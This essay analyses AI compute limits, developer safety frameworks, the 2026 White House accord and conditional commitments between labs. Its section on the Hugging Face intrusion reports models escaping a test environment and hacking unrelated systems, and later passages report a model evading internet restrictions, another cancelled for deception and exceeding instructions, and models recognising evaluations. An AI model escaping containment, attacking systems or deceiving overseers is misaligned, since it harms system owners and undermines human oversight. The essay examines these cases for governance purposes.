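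An expiry date is useful on a permitted increase but harmful on the limit itself. Suppose a regulator lets D use an extra 50,000 chips for a year. If that permission lapses unless renewed, D has to produce evidence again. If the whole cap lapses instead, the regulator has to win the original argument again, possibly against a company that has become much richer. A third approach is to make the increase depend on continuing to meet conditions, as in the AI Diffusion Framework's offer to double a country's cap in return for a security agreement.

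Tying increases to tests makes sense only if the parties choose the tests and pass marks beforehand and someone other than the developer runs the tests. Even then, tests of models are getting less reliable. Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, which makes the apparent improvement in Anthropic's alignment scores harder to interpret. A developer that can't rule out that its model recognised the tests hasn't shown that its safeguards work, so it shouldn't get the increase.

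A limit on risk per month also leaves room for growth, because it doesn't cap the total risk that builds up over the years. AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that a company might have to keep its existential risk below 1% per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11%.

A regulator needs to be able to tighten a limit as well as loosen it. Under Amodei's proposed law, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait considerably. Extending a wait is relatively easy because the company hasn't yet started using the model for that work. Lowering a compute cap after an increase is much harder, since D will have bought the chips and hired people to use them. This favours small increases and testing before D orders the hardware rather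 than after it arrives.

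## What can a developer promise about computers it does not control?

Developer D decides what runs on the 700,000 H100-equivalents it owns or rents, so it can promise a result there, such as a 15% limit on capabilities research. It doesn't decide what runs on the other 300,000, so for those it can only promise its own behaviour: which contracts it signs, what it publishes, whether it hands over a model, and what it does if somebody else exceeds a limit.

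Promises about D's own behaviour can still be strong if they are specific, but leading developers have made few specific ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have detailed rules for testing and protecting their models, but their main safety documents contain little about the companies that host those models and set no limit on customers' AI research.

### Four forms of promise

A guarantee commits D to a result, so D needs the power to bring it about. D has that power over its own chips and most of it over rented ones. D chooses the jobs on its 500,000 rented chips, but the provider's staff run the building and have physical access to the machines. D can guarantee which jobs it runs there, but not that nobody at the provider will ever copy a model's weights.

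D can pass some of its duties on to contractors through contract terms. These might require a contractor to record its chip-hours and ask permission before subcontracting. D can't be sure the contractor will comply, but it can promise to buy only from suppliers that accept these terms and to stop paying any that break them. A cloud partner is harder to pressure if D depends on the chips it rents from that partner. Existing contracts without these terms may run for years, so D should report how much of the contractors' work the new terms cover, for example 75,000 of their 100,000 chips.

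With a disclosure, D promises to publish what it knows and say what it doesn't. Its contractors and cloud partner can report their chip-hours. For the open-weight model, D could count downloads and list companies that openly host it. The download count would be a poor measure of compute, since someone who downloads the model once can run it on one chip or on 10,000.

Finally, D can announce in advance how it will respond if a partner breaks the terms. It might suspend the partner's licence or refuse to supply the next model. This lets D take other people's conduct into account without guaranteeing it.

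| Compute | What D can guarantee | What a contract can add | What D can disclose | How D can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented clusters (500,000) | Which jobs run | Physical security, inspections | Nearly everything | Stop or move the work |
| Cloud partner (150,000) | Nothing after handing over the model | Usage records, checks for misuse | The partner's totals | Suspend the licence |
| Contractors (100,000) | How much work D orders | Chip-hour records, limits on subcontracting | Chip-hours per supplier | Stop paying, cut D's own research |
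| Released weights (50,000) | Nothing after publication | Licence terms that are hard to enforce | Known hosts, but no reliable total | Keep later weights private |

D can sometimes include contractors' compute in a guarantee. Suppose D promises that all capabilities research done for it will stay within 120,000 H100-equivalents. Its contractors use 100,000, so D uses 20,000 of its own. If the contractors report that they have grown to 110,000, D cuts its own research to 10,000 and keeps the promise. This works if the reports arrive promptly and D has enough research of its own to cut. D can't do the same for released weights, because the people running them don't report their compute use to D.

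### What company safety frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets no limit on compute. Its main disclosure promise is a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The scope depends on the model, so the report covers Claude whether Anthropic or Amazon runs it. This resembles the model test from the first section, which is much easier to meet for a disclosure than for a cap because Anthropic can assess a model's risks without controlling the Amazon machines that run it.

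The policy comes closest to addressing contract terms when it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing it, responsible for "reviewing major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy". A hosting agreement could easily qualify, but the policy doesn't mention cloud hosts or rented clusters, or specify what the agreement must contain. It also allows Anthropic to redact a Risk Report because of contractual obligations to third parties. Anthropic could therefore sign a confidentiality clause with a host and later leave the details it covers out of the public version, although it would have to disclose that it had made a redaction.

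Anthropic's policy recommends that all developers restrict what employees and contractors can do, "up to and including the company's CEO", once AI can automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [these industry-wide recommendations] unilaterally". It does plan to keep central logs of all critical activities in its internal AI development. It is unclear whether that includes generating a dataset when a contractor does so on the contractor's own cluster.

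In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third-level security standard must withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger of weapons misuse came from large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards. The current policy promises to maintain or improve the third-level protections. It is unclear from the change or the explanation whether a technician at Amazon or Google counts as an insider. This is a serious gap because Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, so many of the people with physical access to the chips it uses work for other companies.

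OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has "deployed externally, and in some cases internally". A model that Microsoft serves to its own customers is deployed externally, so OpenAI must assess it first. But the framework doesn't specify who watches for misuse on Microsoft's machines or who can switch the model off there. It assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one in the US and one in Ireland, and gives cloud partners no role.

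One line of OpenAI's framework does cover the buildings that house the computers: "Physical security of hosting infrastructure is protected by access controls and inspections". OpenAI rents its compute, so it can keep this promise only if its providers cooperate. The line would be more informative if OpenAI specified who carries out the inspections. The framework also requires screening and training for contractors, but that requirement is for individuals with access to OpenAI's systems, not for suppliers that run OpenAI's models on their own clusters.

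OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's approach to severe risks, beyond what the law requires. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors its frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal settings where the models use tools. OpenAI could list the exceptions so that customers would know whether they include models hosted by partners.

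### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research covers what it does on machines it controls. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

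How much the wait slows research depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a developer needs 60 days to build each model and can't start useful work on one until it is allowed to use the one before. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the cycle by 23%, to 74 days. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends for legislation would lengthen it to 120 to 150 days. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers can keep using an older model during the wait.

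The exemption for safety work could reduce the effect further. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is strengthening its reinforcement-learning environments and pre-training data to improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). The same changes can also make a model more capable. If Anthropic classifies such work by its purpose, a new model could help with it immediately. If it uses Larsen and Dean's rule, which counts work that helps both alignment and capabilities as capabilities research, the model would have to wait. Publishing a few borderline cases and how the company decided them would show which rule it follows.

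As The Straits Times describes it, the wait restricts what Anthropic does with its models but doesn't bind customers or cloud partners. Suppose Anthropic released a new model on day five of the wait. A rival that bought access, or a cloud partner that develops its own models, could use the new model for capabilities research that day, nine days before Anthropic's own researchers could.

Anthropic could promise not to release a model before the wait ends, because it controls every authorised copy until then. This would be simpler than recognising research in its customers' traffic, which Anthropic could argue it can't do reliably, especially if it doesn't keep their prompts. Losing two weeks of sales would be costly, but The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has recently paused the release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. It could also withhold the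 new model from contractors during the wait.

The proposed law might reach further, because Amodei suggests waiting periods during which a frontier model "cannot be used" to enhance future frontier models. It is unclear who this would bind. If the law bound only the developer, customers could start using the model for this research at once. A ban on everyone would require the developer to monitor customers for forbidden research or delay the release by two or three months. Lawmakers would have to choose, because the two versions would place very different burdens on developers.

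### The delayed training run

Anthropic's decision to move pre-training of its next model from November to January is easier to carry out than the wait, because Anthropic starts the run itself. Amodei attributes the delay of at least six weeks to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident. Mathur reports that Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind.

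Delaying one run doesn't by itself limit other research. Anthropic could use its chips during the six weeks for experiments that make the run more effective. The delay is useful mainly for the security work the company does in that time. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code. Outside software can undermine the control test, because a developer that can stop any job on a cluster may still be running programs that someone else wrote and could have tampered with.

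### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint commitment with President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers. The four points contain no compute limit, deadline or penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

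The accord covers "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The duty to monitor applies to each company's models, wherever they run. On a literal reading, Anthropic must monitor Claude even on Amazon's machines, which it can do only with Amazon's help. A company that publishes a model's weights can't monitor the copies other people run at all. Most signatories probably had their own services in mind, and the accord could have made its scope clear with a sentence about published models and models hosted by other companies.

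Microsoft and Amazon, two of the most important hosts, didn't sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Google, which develops models and hosts Claude, did sign. The same Claude model may therefore run on the machines of one company that has accepted the accord and two that haven't. The accord also doesn't restrict capabilities research by partners or customers. The risks it names are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

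An earlier set of promises was clearer about which models it covered. Where the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company concerned, regardless of how many machines ran them. Outsiders could at least roughly check whether a model qualified. But because each company's models were compared only with its own best, a leading company's new model was excluded if it was slightly weaker than that best, while an even weaker model from a company further behind could be covered.

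Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the 2026 accord as a turn towards self-policing. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The signatories accept that it may later make sense to put their four steps into law. A law would have to define the accord's loose terms, starting with "deploying", which may or may not cover a cloud company that serves another firm's model.

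### The Hugging Face intrusion

A model can also affect computers that its developer never chose. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

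None of the four coverage tests deals well with this case. OpenAI neither owned nor rented Hugging Face's servers, and nobody had ordered work on them. Even the model test might not count them, since a model can run on its developer's chips while it sends commands to other machines. This matters little for a compute cap if only a few machines are involved, but it would matter more if agents took over many. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could build a lasting network of hacked machines across the internet. Agents could then do research on compute that nobody logs.

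OpenAI couldn't have used a contract to prevent the intrusion, since it didn't know which company its models would reach. It could only strengthen the barriers around its own machines. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them inside virtual machines, and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI concludes from the incident that it shouldn't rely on a sealed environment alone.

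In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one got past its internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A developer should therefore be careful about guaranteeing that no model will ever reach an outside system, which is what the accord asks companies to "ensure". A more credible promise would be to maintain specific barriers and, if a model gets past them, to stop it, tell the owner of the affected machines and publish what happened.

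Legal liability helps where no contract exists, because the owner of a hacked machine can still sue. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang wants AI labs to be accountable for damage done by their agents. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulation. A developer could fairly be held to that standard when the harm happens on machines it doesn't control, because it would be judged on the precautions it took on its own machines. But courts usually act after the harm, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed what any company can pay.

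### Weights that cannot be recalled

Publishing weights permanently ends the developer's control, so any guarantee has to come before release. D could promise to test how dangerous a model becomes once somebody removes its safeguards, and to keep the weights private if it is too dangerous. Under OpenAI's framework, the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and it considers its "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. The protections the framework lists, such as encryption and approval by several people, are for unreleased weights and would have no effect on a copy that anyone can download.

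A licence is hard to enforce. D could forbid users of its open-weight model to run large capabilities projects, and it might sue a well-known company that advertised one, but it would never hear about most of the others. D could also state in advance how it would respond to such projects, such as by withholding its next model, but that wouldn't affect the copies of this one.

Publishing a model's weights can also defeat a promise to wait before using the model for capabilities research. If D promised a 14-day wait but published the weights on the day training finished, the wait would restrict only D, and everyone else could start that research immediately. D would also have to promise to keep the weights private at least until the wait ends. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international discussions of standards to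 cover both open and closed models. Common standards would help because one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model.

### Are one-sided promises worth making?

Critics doubt that developers will keep voluntary promises that become burdensome. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, a set of required safeguards, by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, when Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections in May 2025, it had defined the capabilities that would call for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

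The changelog in the current policy shows that Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Claude 4 Opus. The change was public, but Obsolete found that the main version history didn't highlight it. This is good evidence that a company can withdraw a promise shortly before it would have to act on it. A six-month notice period for weakening a policy would make that harder, because Anthropic would have had to either keep the promise for Claude 4 Opus or openly break it.

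Mowshowitz also considers the promises too small, and calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He praises Anthropic and OpenAI for inviting outside evaluators, but thinks the companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that companies could tailor risk reports to satisfy a law without changing how they operate. A narrow promise would make this particularly easy, since D could report accurately on 700,000 chips and omit its contractors.

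Defenders of narrow promises point to competitors. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped this commitment, reasoning that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted comparable ones.

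Suppose two rivals each have a fleet the same size as D's, and all three companies spend 66% of their compute on capabilities research. If D alone cuts its share to 15%, its research compute falls by 77%, but the three companies' combined research compute falls by only 26%. Even that may overstate the effect on the frontier, since either rival could build the next leading model by itself. But D's restraint would have more effect if D were well ahead or if its rivals relied on copying its methods.

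This is a fair argument for choosing a looser limit, but it doesn't justify leaving machines out of the count. As calculated earlier, a 15% cap that leaves out D's contractors allows about 26% once their compute is counted. If competition keeps D from doing less research than that, it could promise to stay below 26% of all the compute used on its behalf. This would allow as much research as the narrower promise without misleading anyone about the total.

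Amodei believes that when one company takes a step alone, its competitors can come to follow. He has new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he finds that competitors then take an interest in those practices. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI followed, and the White House accord also calls for independent assessments. These events fit his theory, but the Hugging Face intrusion had already put all the companies under pressure to accept outside checks. Accepting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up research compute, so the example doesn't show that rivals would copy a 15% cap.

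### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is meant to meet both objections. The developer promises to do more if its rivals do, so it doesn't have to fall behind alone. It also states the terms beforehand, so critics can check whether it keeps them. The appendix to Anthropic's policy contains three such commitments. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

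| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
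| The race is close and one competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific | Its choice |

The last row shows a gap between the commitments. Amodei says leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a close race is likely. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix doesn't apply, but that leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

OpenAI has a condition that works in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. Together, the two policies are fragile, because a third company that released a powerful model with weak safeguards could both free Anthropic from its promise to match competitors and give OpenAI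 a reason to relax its requirements. Conditional commitments are supposed to keep the least careful company from influencing the others in this way.

The conditions are also hard to check. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information about its competitors to know whether a commitment applies. It can also change the conditions, as it did in July 2026, when it revised its definition of dramatic acceleration to require roughly a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic has a reason for this, since progress that isn't speeding up may not be about to run out of control, but the change narrows the commitment. Anthropic also decides whether the condition has been met.

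A release is much easier to observe. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too often deceptive and exceeded its instructions, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond in kind by releasing no new model at its Opus or Mythos level until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own top models or another company caught up with Opus 5.5. Anyone could have seen whether OpenAI had released an upgrade. But this arrangement would still have let both companies keep using stronger unreleased models for their own research.

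Conditions based on research compute would cover this, if the companies published audited shares of the kind Larsen and Dean propose. For example, D could keep its research at 15% as long as two named rivals stayed at or below 20%, and raise it to at most 25% if either exceeded 20%. The 25% ceiling prevents one reckless rival from releasing D from its commitment entirely. D should also allow for audit errors. If an audit can be wrong by three percentage points, a rival that uses 18% might report 21%. D could wait for two reports in a row above 20% before raising its share, and return to 15% once the rival was back at or below 20%.

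All three companies would have to count the same machines. If D counted its contractors' machines and a rival didn't, the rival could report 15% while using 26%, and D would never be released from its promise.

Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. This body could define the shares and decide whether a rival had exceeded them, which would stop D from judging its own case. Amodei expects some forms of coordination between companies to be legally difficult, so governments may have to help.

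D's promise needs a separate condition for developers that refuse to take part. If it depended on every competitor in the world, one company in another country could prevent it from ever taking effect. D could instead promise to stay at 15% for as long as an independent evaluator judges it to be at least six months ahead of any developer outside the arrangement. This would require good tests of the outside developers' models, but no information about their chips.
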